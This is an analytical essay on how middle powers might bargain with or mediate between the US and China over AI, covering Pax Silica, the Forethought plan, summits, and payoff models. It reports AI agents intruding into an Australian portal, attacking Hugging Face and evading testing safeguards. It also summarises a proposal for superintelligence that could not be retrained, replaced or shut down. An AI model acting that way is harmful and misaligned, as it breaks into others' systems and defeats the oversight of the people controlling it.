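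Washington may also create an inner circle within Pax Silica. On 15 November 2026 ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration, which proposes five working groups on matters such as supply chains and security. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the Emirates and Britain. Neither Kazakhstan nor the European Union signed. They may have been absent only because the event was a retreat for founders. But if the working groups come to control the real benefits, a country that hedges could remain a member and gain very little.

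### The Forethought plan

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, has published a much bolder plan for middle powers. Middle powers are states that have substantial capacity and influence but cannot match the United States or China. The plan is mainly for liberal democracies with some leverage over AI, such as Britain and other European countries, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

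The essay predicts that American companies will develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This could give the United States overwhelming military power and, in the essay's example, 99 per cent of world output. But China might develop it first, or win the industrial race that follows. The essay therefore argues that Washington needs the middle powers' help, and that they should give it in return for lasting access to the best AI and the technologies it produces, including weapons.

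The middle powers need an alternative in case Washington refuses, and the author thinks only China can provide one. If China offered them its best AI and the United States did not, they should be willing to change sides. This ultimately means threatening to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States. The author concedes that no mainstream politician would consider this today, but thinks that may change as governments realise how powerful AI is becoming.

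In the first stage of the plan, middle powers try to keep as much economic and military leverage as they can while AI improves rapidly. They should demand the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. The essay suggests several ways to get this:

- Host secure data centres for AI companies in exchange for guaranteed access. The companies would also gain some independence from the US government.
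- Use American AI so widely that cutting these countries off would cost the companies a great deal of revenue.
- Invest billions or even trillions in AI companies after they go public, in return for access guarantees.
- Support American foreign policy, so that Washington wants its partners to stay strong.
- Build a relationship with China, so that the alternative is credible.

One proposal is that middle powers should not try to build rival frontier models, because catching up seems too hard. They would instead build factories, robots, batteries and chips, which become more valuable when combined with AI. Those with nuclear weapons would also make sure they could still retaliate after an attack.

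Access to AI alone might keep these countries prosperous. Making a product with AI also requires factories, skilled people, suppliers and a trusted brand. If competition keeps AI cheap, the owners of these may collect most of the profit, and many of them are outside the United States. This would not hold if a single AI company had no competitors and charged much more, or if robots eventually made the foreign factories and workers less necessary.

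Later in the plan, middle powers would demand "kill switches" on American data centres. If the United States withdrew access after achieving superintelligence, its allies could destroy the data centres. The idea addresses a real problem, because Washington might break its promise once it no longer needed anyone's chips. But Washington would have to accept the switches beforehand, and its allies would have to be ready to attack a country far stronger than themselves.

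In the first stage, middle powers would ask for a pause or slowdown in AI development. If the United States refused, they would move to the second stage and demand that it design its superintelligence not to help crush them. The United States could still become far richer than everyone else, but its AI would not attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. They would demand the same of China if it built superintelligence first.

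The paper's hopeful case is that the United States might give up very little in return for its allies' economic cooperation, since conquering them is not an important goal. Its pessimistic case is that a truly binding promise would have to survive every American attempt to undo it, such as retraining the AI, replacing it or bombing the computers it ran on. The United States would in effect have to hand over military and political power to AI for good, which the paper admits might seem insane to Americans.

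It would also be very hard to verify, because inspectors would have to judge whether people and other AI systems could still overpower a company's model. The author compares this to predicting "who would win this civil war." Checking how the company had trained the model would not be enough. The middle powers' leverage shrinks as the United States pulls ahead, so they should start early with smaller demands. They could, for example, ask to see the rules that govern powerful AI used by the US government, and argue for military AI that obeys international law.

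The author lives in Britain, admits bias, and is unsure whether stronger middle powers would be good for the world. They would make a failure of American democracy less dangerous, and they could press both superpowers to slow down. But a world with more strong powers might be more prone to war, reckless competition and attacks with biological weapons. Alerting these governments to superintelligence could also make it arrive sooner.

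### Would Washington believe the threat?

A threat to side with China works only if the country making it would be better off carrying it out than giving in. Suppose a middle power values full access to American AI at 10, restricted access at 4, and Chinese AI at 6. If it would also lose 5 in trade and military protection by changing sides, it would end up with 1. It would do better to accept restricted access, and Washington can see this. If it would lose only 1, it would end up with 5, which is more than the 4 from restricted access, so the threat is credible.

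Withholding chips or equipment would probably be very risky for Japan and South Korea, because both rely on the United States for defence. It would be less risky for a country without an American alliance, but most such countries have none to withhold.

Washington could also try to block the sales. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that American rules already cover some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology. According to the paper, even a mild joint effort by middle powers could lead the United States to attach conditions to chip licences, use security ties as pressure or threaten tariffs. A threat to supply China would surely provoke a stronger response.

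American companies need European lithography machines, Japanese materials and Korean high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. Brookings agrees that the dependence is mutual but rejects using these supplies as pressure. It wants middle powers to pool some computing power, data and purchasing so that no single supplier could cut them off. That plan is less likely to start a confrontation, but it needs several hundred billion dollars, while the European and national funds now within reach amount to tens of billions.

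Forethought's worry about access is well founded. In June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic, an American AI company, to bar foreigners from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Foreign customers who had paid for the models lost access because of a decision their governments had no part in.

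China is not a dependable alternative either. Outlook Business reports that Beijing has been considering restrictions on foreign access to some of its advanced models. Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and some come close to the best American ones. They are a useful fallback, but a country can use them without siding with China, so they do not make a threat to send chips there more believable.

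One reader of the Forethought essay doubted that most middle powers could build many data centres, and asked whether they would stay together or make separate deals with Washington. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates have already made their own.

### What Australia learned late

Being a trusted partner with good access to American technology does not guarantee a country prompt warning when that technology goes wrong. Australia attended the first Pax Silica meeting and later joined. In September 2026 it learned that an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, had intruded into one of its government portals in June. The delay could have come from slow detection or slow reporting.

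The signatories of the San Francisco Declaration, which Australia signed two months later, promise to protect sensitive technology from theft and hostile buyers, and to protect the ports, networks and energy systems that AI supply chains need. The declaration still does not require American developers to tell a partner government that their AI has entered its computers. The proposed working group on security and resilience could take this up. Washington had meanwhile agreed to set up a direct channel with Beijing for serious AI incidents.

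Australia's case also shows a weakness in plans that rely on access to AI. A middle power could get all the chips and models it asked for and still depend on American companies to tell it about accidents.

### Separate deals and deals over their heads

Middle powers often want different things, which makes them easy to divide. France at first opposed the European Union's entry into Pax Silica, and EU countries compete over where to put data centres and whose companies to support. Japan's Noetra project, which is building AI for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so Tokyo has a strong reason not to provoke Washington. South Korea wants licences for its companies' plants in China. If it threatened to withhold memory chips from American buyers, Washington could offer SK hynix a licence for its Dalian plant, leaving any partners that had joined the threat exposed.

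This works the same way as the bribe in the stag hunt, where paying one side also removes the other side's reason to cooperate. Countries that joined together to coerce both superpowers would face such offers from both. A single supplier without competitors is harder to bypass. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, whereas high-bandwidth memory has more than one maker, including the American company Micron.

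Not every separate deal is divide and rule. The Korean waivers seem to have been an attempt to spare an ally, and there is no sign that Washington meant to divide anyone. The draft letter on Pax Silica comes closer to divide and rule. Brookings notes that it never names China and that its ban on "duplicative" groups is broad enough to cover one formed by the middle powers. If Washington enforced such a ban, it would keep its partners from combining, much as some employers in Simmel's time did by refusing to negotiate with anyone who spoke for several trades.

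Washington and Beijing can also change the terms between themselves, and may do so in the dialogue they agreed on in September 2026. US controls can change quickly. In 2025 the United States required a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and it later reversed the decision. The reversal did little for China in practice, since Nvidia reported that it was still effectively shut out of China's data-centre market by the end of its 2026 financial year.

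A wider relaxation of American export controls would affect the third countries differently. The Emirates gave up Chinese partners partly to reassure Washington that American chips would not reach China, and that reassurance would lose much of its value if Washington let China buy similar chips directly. South Korea's SK hynix could equip its Dalian plant without asking for a waiver, but its Chinese competitors might get the same machines.

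## Countries that try to mediate on AI safety, 2023–2026

A country that wants to help the United States and China agree on AI safety can offer them a place to meet, carry messages between them, draft a technical text that both can accept, or check whether each is keeping its commitments. A host needs a guest list that both sides will tolerate. A messenger needs discretion, as Pakistan did when it carried messages between the two countries in 1971, and a drafter needs experts whom both sides respect. Checking is the hardest of the four, because each rival has to let the checker look at its AI and believe what the checker reports about the other's.

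### Britain's summit at Bletchley Park

In November 2023, Britain hosted governments, AI companies and researchers at Bletchley Park for the first global summit on AI safety, which produced the start of a common text. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, invited China, although some members of his own party objected. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, and the United States sent Vice President Kamala Harris.

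Both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories recognised that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They promised to study the risks together but accepted no limits on what they could build.

On the second day of the summit, a smaller group of governments agreed with leading AI companies that governments should help test new models before release. China did not take part, so the part of the summit that came closest to verification left out one of the two rivals. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to do such testing, and the United States announced one of its own.

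The summit also led to an international scientific report on AI safety, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired. About 30 countries, including the United States and China, nominated advisers, and the first full edition came out in January 2025. The report gave American and Chinese officials the same summary of the evidence, but neither government took on any obligations as a result.

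Two weeks after Sunak's Bletchley summit, President Biden and President Xi met in California and agreed that their officials would hold talks on AI. Bletchley may have made this easier by showing that the two governments could endorse the same document about AI, but the two leaders arranged the talks themselves.

### One day in Geneva

American and Chinese officials held those talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Switzerland supplied the venue but had no role in the discussion. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office in January 2025.

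In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks may have helped lead to this agreement, though there is no sign that the Swiss did. The talks had so little lasting effect that *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) could present the contacts of September 2026 as the two countries' first AI dialogue.

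### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore concentrated on producing a technical document. In April 2025, while many machine-learning researchers were in the city for a conference, its government brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries to discuss AI safety research. They included staff of American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and Chinese academics from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The following month, the participants published the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities.

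The document divides the research into assessing the risks of an AI system, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling them once they are in use. It also explains why competitors might cooperate on some safety research, such as how to evaluate risks or verify claims. This research gives nobody much of a commercial or military advantage, while an accident hurts everyone in the field. Rival aircraft makers share information about crashes for a similar reason.

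Among the meetings before 2026, this is the best example of a third country helping Americans and Chinese write something technical together. But the participants were researchers, and the text did not commit their governments. It also lists problems to work on, and an agreement between states would need answers to some of them, such as how to measure a dangerous capability in a way both sides accept.

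### Delhi and the summer of 2026

India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was much larger than Bletchley and less concerned with safety. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration, which relied on voluntary schemes for sharing AI tools and know-how. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, rejected global governance of AI outright during the summit. India wanted more countries to benefit from the technology. According to *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion piece in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, India has consistently argued that governance must not freeze the gap between countries that have advanced AI and those that don't.

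| Statement | United States | China | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Joint study of the risks |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Work on common thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Voluntary sharing of tools and know-how |
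| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Mandatory testing and a possible international institution |

Both powers signed only when the text required very little of them. Five statements are a small sample, and American policy changed when President Trump took office between the Seoul and Paris meetings, so the demands of each text cannot fully explain who signed. Still, a host who wants both signatures has a reason to keep a declaration vague, much as the eight non-aligned states did in 1962.

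By the summer of 2026 the United States and China were increasingly gathering their own supporters, the United States in Pax Silica and China in WAICO. The United Nations had scheduled the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all its members, for Geneva that July. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing guide prepared for another dialogue that month, describes the summer's summits as evidence that the two countries were moving further apart.

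### Tran's theory of trusted intermediaries

In *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics argues that certain countries, which Tran calls technological swing states, could do more than host meetings. They have substantial technical and political capacity and can work with both Washington and Beijing, but they cannot impose rules on anyone.

Tran begins by noting that a large AI model is so complex that even someone with full access to it may not be able to trace why it produced a particular answer. In one experiment, an image classifier labelled huskies as wolves when there was snow in the background. Different methods for explaining such decisions after the fact can give contradictory explanations of the same output. Companies and governments also have commercial and military reasons to keep their models secret.

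Tran argues that if nobody can rely on explanations of the model itself, trust has to come from the procedures around it, such as tests, outside audits, certificates and accident reports. Tran compares this to drug regulation, where regulators can approve a drug without fully understanding how it works, provided it has gone through clinical trials and someone monitors its effects after it goes on sale. Authority therefore moves towards whoever runs trusted procedures. Because Washington and Beijing cannot inspect each other's AI, a country that both trust could get the chance to certify systems and translate between their rules.

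Tran describes three strategies, each with a country as its example:

| Strategy | Country | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Delay and hedging | South Korea | Put off a binding choice while both powers need what the country makes |
| Selective alignment | Singapore | Cooperate with each power on particular tasks, using rules and audits that fit several systems |
| Normative intermediation | India | Change how governments describe the problem, so that others adopt its aims |

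South Korea is relevant here because it makes memory chips. More than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, while it depends on the United States for its security, so firmly siding with either would do it great harm. Tran regards the American waivers for Samsung's and SK hynix's Chinese plants as options that gave it time, but Washington ended them at the end of 2025. Tran also cites as partial protection South Korea's place in the top tier of the AI Diffusion Framework, an American export-control scheme that Washington scrapped in May 2025. More importantly for mediation, Seoul was bargaining for its own companies throughout, and it did not certify anything for the two rivals or carry offers between them.

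Singapore fits the idea of a trusted certifier better. Tran points out that a chip factory ties its owner to particular suppliers and customers, whereas standards and data rules are easier to adapt, so Singapore risks less by working with several partners at once. It issued a Model AI Governance Framework in 2019 and has updated it since. Companies across South-East Asia also depend on its data centres and undersea cables, which gives its audit rules influence beyond its borders. Yet these rules help companies show that they are managing their own AI responsibly, which is a much smaller task than telling the US government what a Chinese military laboratory is doing.

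India tries to shape the aims of AI governance. When it chaired the G20 group of large economies in 2023, it pushed for language about development and inclusion, and Tran reports that later AI negotiations took up similar language. India could do this because it belongs to American-led technology partnerships and also has a large following among developing countries. It continued the effort at the 2026 summit, where the United States and China both endorsed a text on the spread of AI's benefits. This counts as influence over rules, but none of Tran's three countries has brokered an agreement between the two powers, and Tran does not claim that any has. Tran describes the paper as an initial exploration and does not offer a full causal theory.

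The argument from secrecy to certification also has a gap. Developers do not fully understand their own models, and neither government knows what the other country's developers are doing. Careful testing by a third country can help with models that developers hand over but not with those they hide, and two rivals would worry most about hidden work. The third country would need a right to look for it, which is close to what Khrushchev refused during the test ban talks.

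Suppose Washington would keep a limit on some dangerous kind of AI only if it were at least 75 per cent sure that Beijing was keeping it too, and that it starts out 60 per cent sure. Suppose also that a certifier passes 95 per cent of countries that comply. If it passes 40 per cent of those that cheat, a certificate raises Washington's confidence to (0.6 × 0.95)/(0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.4), or 78 per cent, which is enough. If it passes 60 per cent of cheats, Washington's confidence rises to only 70 per cent. With these numbers, a certifier has to catch slightly more than half of all cheats for its approval to change Washington's decision, however neutral and well liked it is.

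### The call of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, 22 of them published a joint appeal that President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway had initiated. The appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), refers to recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and broke into real computer systems. That July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

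The signatories addressed a demand to each of three groups:

- AI companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and access for independent evaluators.
- Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

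The signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. (Finland's president and prime minister both signed.)

| Region | Countries |
|---|---|
| Europe | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain |
| Middle East and Central Asia | Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates |
| Asia-Pacific | Australia, Singapore |
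| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| North America | Canada |

By the next day the number of countries had risen to 21, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

The United States and China did not sign. Neither did Britain, France, Japan or India, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). South Korea did not sign either. The group therefore lacked most of the governments whose AI industry or control of supply chains was large enough to affect both powers. The main exception was the Netherlands, where ASML makes its lithography machines. Singapore was the only one of Tran's three swing states to sign. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that AI risks cross borders and that effective safeguards would need international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and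 other nations in call for control*.

The appeal drew signatories from both powers' rival groups. Kazakhstan belongs to both, and the Emirates and Singapore are in the American one. A country could evidently sign without angering its main supplier, perhaps because the text required so little. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the appeal, but Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it is not binding, creates no agency and doesn't specify the thresholds that would trigger a meeting.

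The signatories were proposing an institution that would write common standards and eventually check compliance, but they had no such institution to offer the two powers that week. They were also asking for rules that would apply to everyone, which is a different aim from helping two rivals reach a settlement. Many of these leaders wanted a part in the decision.

### The two powers make their own arrangement

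Washington and Beijing had started discussing AI incidents before the appeal came out. On Sunday 20 September, Treasury Secretary Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York for about eight hours to settle economic questions before Xi's state visit to Washington, which began three days later. The Tribune reported that they also discussed a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) carried the official Chinese description of the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive.

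At that summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up the bilateral channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two governments described the AI arrangements similarly but used different names. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed to use that term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry called it the China-US AI Dialogue.

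No third government appears in the reported accounts of how this came about. The venues were American, the economic officials already had a line of communication through their trade talks, and the leaders made the deal in person. The two countries' officials were discussing an incident channel the day before the appeal was published, so the appeal cannot have given them the idea. Diplomats had presumably been preparing the appeal for some time, so Washington and Beijing may have known about it and wanted to show that they were acting, but there is no direct evidence of this.

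The United States and China had stronger reasons to discuss AI than pressure from other countries. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published ten days before the summit, attributed AI's place at the top of the agenda to concern about catastrophic risks. American AI agents had broken into real systems that summer, and either government could mistake such an intrusion by the other's AI for a deliberate attack. Simmel thought mediation works when the situation itself favours peace. In this case, both governments could see the need for a phone line without a mediator pointing it out.

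The agreement left out the details that a drafter might have supplied. The Tribune compares the channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Those governments knew what a nuclear incident looked like, but nobody has agreed on what an AI incident is or what each side must report. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says that if AI agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that it had not ordered an attack.

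### What came of the November exchange

The two governments had promised to hold the next exchange by November. Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange testing methods. He had also said that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported.

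The most specific result concerned military AI. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that he counted this among the trip's main achievements. The agreement would go further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons.

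However, the evidence for the agreement comes almost entirely from Bessent's account. The agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, quoted Xi more generally, as telling Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and make sure that it "remains under human control". The Chinese foreign ministry's summary mentioned no limits on military systems. A Czech report, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, points out that the American side has not defined human involvement either. It could mean that an officer must approve each strike, or only the operation as a whole, with the strikes left to the software.

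Trump announced "joint guardrails" for AI at the White House on 20 November. This was a change of tone from September, when he resisted new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the United States and China would negotiate them. The Chinese account of his meeting with Xi promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

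The leaders' meeting lasted about an hour and also covered trade, Iran and farm exports, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Reports of the summit mention neither an agreed definition of an incident nor an exchange of testing methods, though officials may have discussed both privately. By the end of November, neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the military understanding, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

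The United States and China kept competing during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Bessent insisted that the military understanding was unrelated to this rivalry.

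### Switzerland, the Vatican or nobody

Switzerland is an obvious candidate for a neutral go-between. It hosted the 2024 talks, Geneva is due to host the next global AI summit in 2027, and Swiss diplomats have passed messages between Washington and Tehran since 1980 because the United States and Iran have no embassies in each other's capitals. The United States and China have less need of a go-between, since they do have embassies and their presidents met three times between May and November 2026. Switzerland could still help if relations broke down, or host a meeting of technical experts that neither side wanted to hold on the other's territory.

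The Vatican has moral authority and experience as a mediator. Its diplomats settled a dangerous border dispute between Argentina and Chile in 1984, and Pope Francis helped the United States and Cuba restore relations in 2014. The Church has also taken a public interest in the ethics of AI. But its position between Washington and Beijing is awkward, because Pope Leo XIV is American and the Holy See has diplomatic relations with Taiwan rather than the People's Republic. It has, however, had an agreement with Beijing on the appointment of bishops since 2018. Leo could appeal to both leaders' consciences or carry a private message, as Norman Cousins did in the 1960s. Vatican diplomats would need outside experts to judge whether a model was safe.

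There is a fairly strong case against using a go-between to arrange meetings or carry messages. The presidents talk to each other, and their economic officials meet often. A messenger would add delay, which could be disastrous if an AI system were attacking a power grid, and Simmel thought unnecessary mediation did harm. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, interviewed in the Straits Times preview of the Shenzhen talks, thinks Trump feels free to allow discussions because he is confident that the United States is ahead. No third country gave him that confidence. Chan considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If he is right, a third country would also have little to verify.

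The Tribune article makes the opposite case on behalf of countries other than the United States and China. If Washington and Beijing define an incident and a dangerous capability between themselves, everyone else may have to accept their definitions. The article urges India to help shape these terms now, while competition for markets still gives both powers a reason to listen to it. This would serve India's interests, but it could also help the two powers. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there were still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors might start or escalate a war. Researchers in a third country could write such scenarios without access to either side's secrets, and American and Chinese experts have already worked on a common text in Singapore.

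Certification is the area where the two powers can rely least on their own institutions. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These auditors will do some of the work that Tran assigns to trusted states. But American companies will choose and pay them, under an agreement with the American government, so Beijing has little reason to accept their findings. Washington would have as little reason to trust auditors hired by Chinese companies. Both governments might find a third country's inspectors more acceptable, but neither has publicly offered to let them in.

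## Whether a third AI pole gains more by exploiting or by mediating

A country that offered to inspect American and Chinese AI would take on difficult work and might lose sales to both. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the country earns from the rivalry, how badly an AI disaster would hurt it, and how much it can improve the chance of an agreement.

### What each role is worth

Suppose the rivalry brings a third AI pole a rent *r*, meaning money or concessions that it gets only because the two powers compete. The rivalry also carries a risk *h* of a disaster that would cost the third *L*. A safety agreement would lower the rent to *r′* and the risk to *h′*. Mediating costs *k*, earns standing worth *f*, and raises the chance of an agreement by *m*. Mediating pays if:

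m[(h − h′)L − (r − r′)] + f > k

The part in square brackets is the value of an agreement to the third party, which is the average damage it avoids minus the rent it loses. The numbers below are invented and all cover the same period, say ten years.

| | Without an agreement | With an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | r = 10 | r′ = 4 |
| Risk of disaster | h = 2% | h′ = 0.5% |
| Cost of a disaster | L = 1,000 | L = 1,000 |

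The third loses k = 1 by mediating and gains standing worth f = 0.5. An agreement spares it 0.015 × 1,000 = 15 in expected damage but takes away 6 in rent, for a net gain of 9. If mediating raises the chance of an agreement by m, it is worthwhile when 9m + 0.5 > 1, so m must be more than about 5.6 percentage points.

If the third would lose only 400 in a disaster, the agreement would save it 6, exactly as much as it lost in rent. If it would lose less than 400, it would be better off if the talks failed. It might still offer to host them if the standing it gained was worth more than the expense, and a host with that motive doesn't need the talks to achieve anything.

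The 5.6 per cent assumes that the third keeps its full rent until there is an agreement. Suppose it must first give up the 6, for instance by cancelling a special deal with one side that makes the other distrust it. It then loses 6 even if the talks fail, and mediating pays only if 15m + 0.5 > 1 + 6, or m > 43%. Smaller sacrifices have a large effect too:

| Share of the 6 that the third gives up before talks | How much it must raise the chance of an agreement |
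|---|---|
| None | 5.6 points |
| A quarter | 19 points |
| Half | 29 points |
| All | 43 points |

These figures also assume that the rivals would never agree on their own. If they had a 30 per cent chance of doing so, the third would have lost the rent in those cases anyway, and the 43 would fall to about 31.

### Bargaining and mediating at once

Much depends on whether one country can mediate between the rivals while selling to them on good terms. Governments have at least shown they can join one side's group and still call for common rules. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the September 2026 call for control of frontier models, and in November they joined the US-led San Francisco Declaration, as VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported. Germany and the Netherlands also signed the September call, and according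 to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), Washington expected both to sign the declaration a week later.

This is weak evidence, because signing an appeal is much easier than mediating. The Chinese government also noticed which side these countries had joined. When asked about the declaration, a foreign ministry spokeswoman said that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings.

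A better argument for combining the roles is that a supplier to both powers has something to lose if either cheats. If one secretly gained a decisive lead, the supplier could no longer play it off against the other. Kydd's model of trust requires a mediator who would rather have no deal than one that a party exploits, and such a supplier nearly fits that description. Its sales also give it some idea of what each side is building, though it would soon lose customers if it shared that information.

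But bargaining conflicts with mediating, because a seller gets its best terms when each rival fears that the seller will help the other, and a mediator has to calm that fear. The rivals can also see the third's rent more easily than its fear of a disaster. If they believe it would lose 300 in a disaster rather than 1,000, they will calculate that an agreement would leave it 1.5 worse off, and suspect it of stalling. The third could reassure them by turning down a profitable but dangerous sale, which means giving up some of its rent first.

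*Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* (Capri, 2026) recommends that middle powers encourage safety cooperation with both the US and China through academic exchanges and non-governmental organisations. But Capri thinks that old alliances and distrust of Beijing require them to align with Silicon Valley first. Aligning first may work for informal contacts, but it would be a poor starting point for a country that hoped to verify Chinese compliance.

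The third could also exploit the rivalry on one subject and mediate on another. For example, it could bargain over data centres while helping to define a serious AI incident, and lose no rent from the result. But a narrow agreement achieves less. If it lowered the risk only from 2 per cent to 1.8, it would be worth 2 to the third, which would have to raise the chance of an agreement by 25 percentage points to cover the same costs. The costs of so small a task would probably be lower too.

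### How bidding can speed up the race

The comparison so far treats the risk of disaster as fixed while the third bargains, but a third that sells chips or engineering help to a rival may raise that risk. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence makes three dangers worse: war between great powers, loss of control over the AI, and damage to liberal democracy. With the invented values, each extra tenth of a percentage point of risk lowers the third's payoff by 1, so bargaining that raised the risk by a full percentage point would wipe out the rent of 10.

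In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model when two states would choose to pause. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. Each state either races or pauses, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe that hurts both. How much is left for a mediator to do varies greatly across the model's four possible situations.

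| Situation | What the two states do | What a mediator could add |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause because they fear catastrophe | Little, since they would pause anyway |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to | Reassurance, which could decide the outcome |
| Preemption | Both race because each fears the other will win | Little, unless something changes the payoffs |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Little, unless the laggard's payoffs change |

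Roussel and colleagues find that preemption dominates when the two states are nearly level, because they are then most tempted to cut corners on safety. Simmel's small third party also has the most influence when the two rivals are nearly level. A third AI pole would therefore be in the strongest position to sell its support when doing so is most dangerous, and it could make the race worse if it helped the weaker side catch up.

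A third pole might do some good by promising to keep trading with whichever power lost, because in the model a joint pause is easier when the winner's advantage is smaller. In a simplified version, two equal states compete for a prize worth 1 and the loser gets nothing. If both pause, each expects 0.5. A state that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe, which has a 15% chance, so it expects 0.85 − 0.15C, where C is the harm from the catastrophe. Pausing is better only if C is above about 2.3. If the loser could still count on 0.3, a joint pause would be worth 0.65 to each state, and C would only have to exceed about 1.3.

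### Free-riders and runaway leads

Other countries benefit from a safety agreement without contributing to the mediation. Suppose that 20 countries have the same stakes and that one of them could raise the chance of an agreement by 2 percentage points. Each would gain 0.02 × 9 = 0.18. After counting its costs and standing, the mediator would lose 0.32 overall, so it would not volunteer, even though the other 19 would together gain more than 3. They could easily compensate it for its loss, but each would prefer that another country did so.

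Replaceability matters here, as it does for brokers in a network. If another government would have mediated just as well, the third has made no difference and *m* is zero. Restraint can also make no difference. If the third refuses a dangerous sale that a competitor then makes, it loses the rent without reducing the risk.

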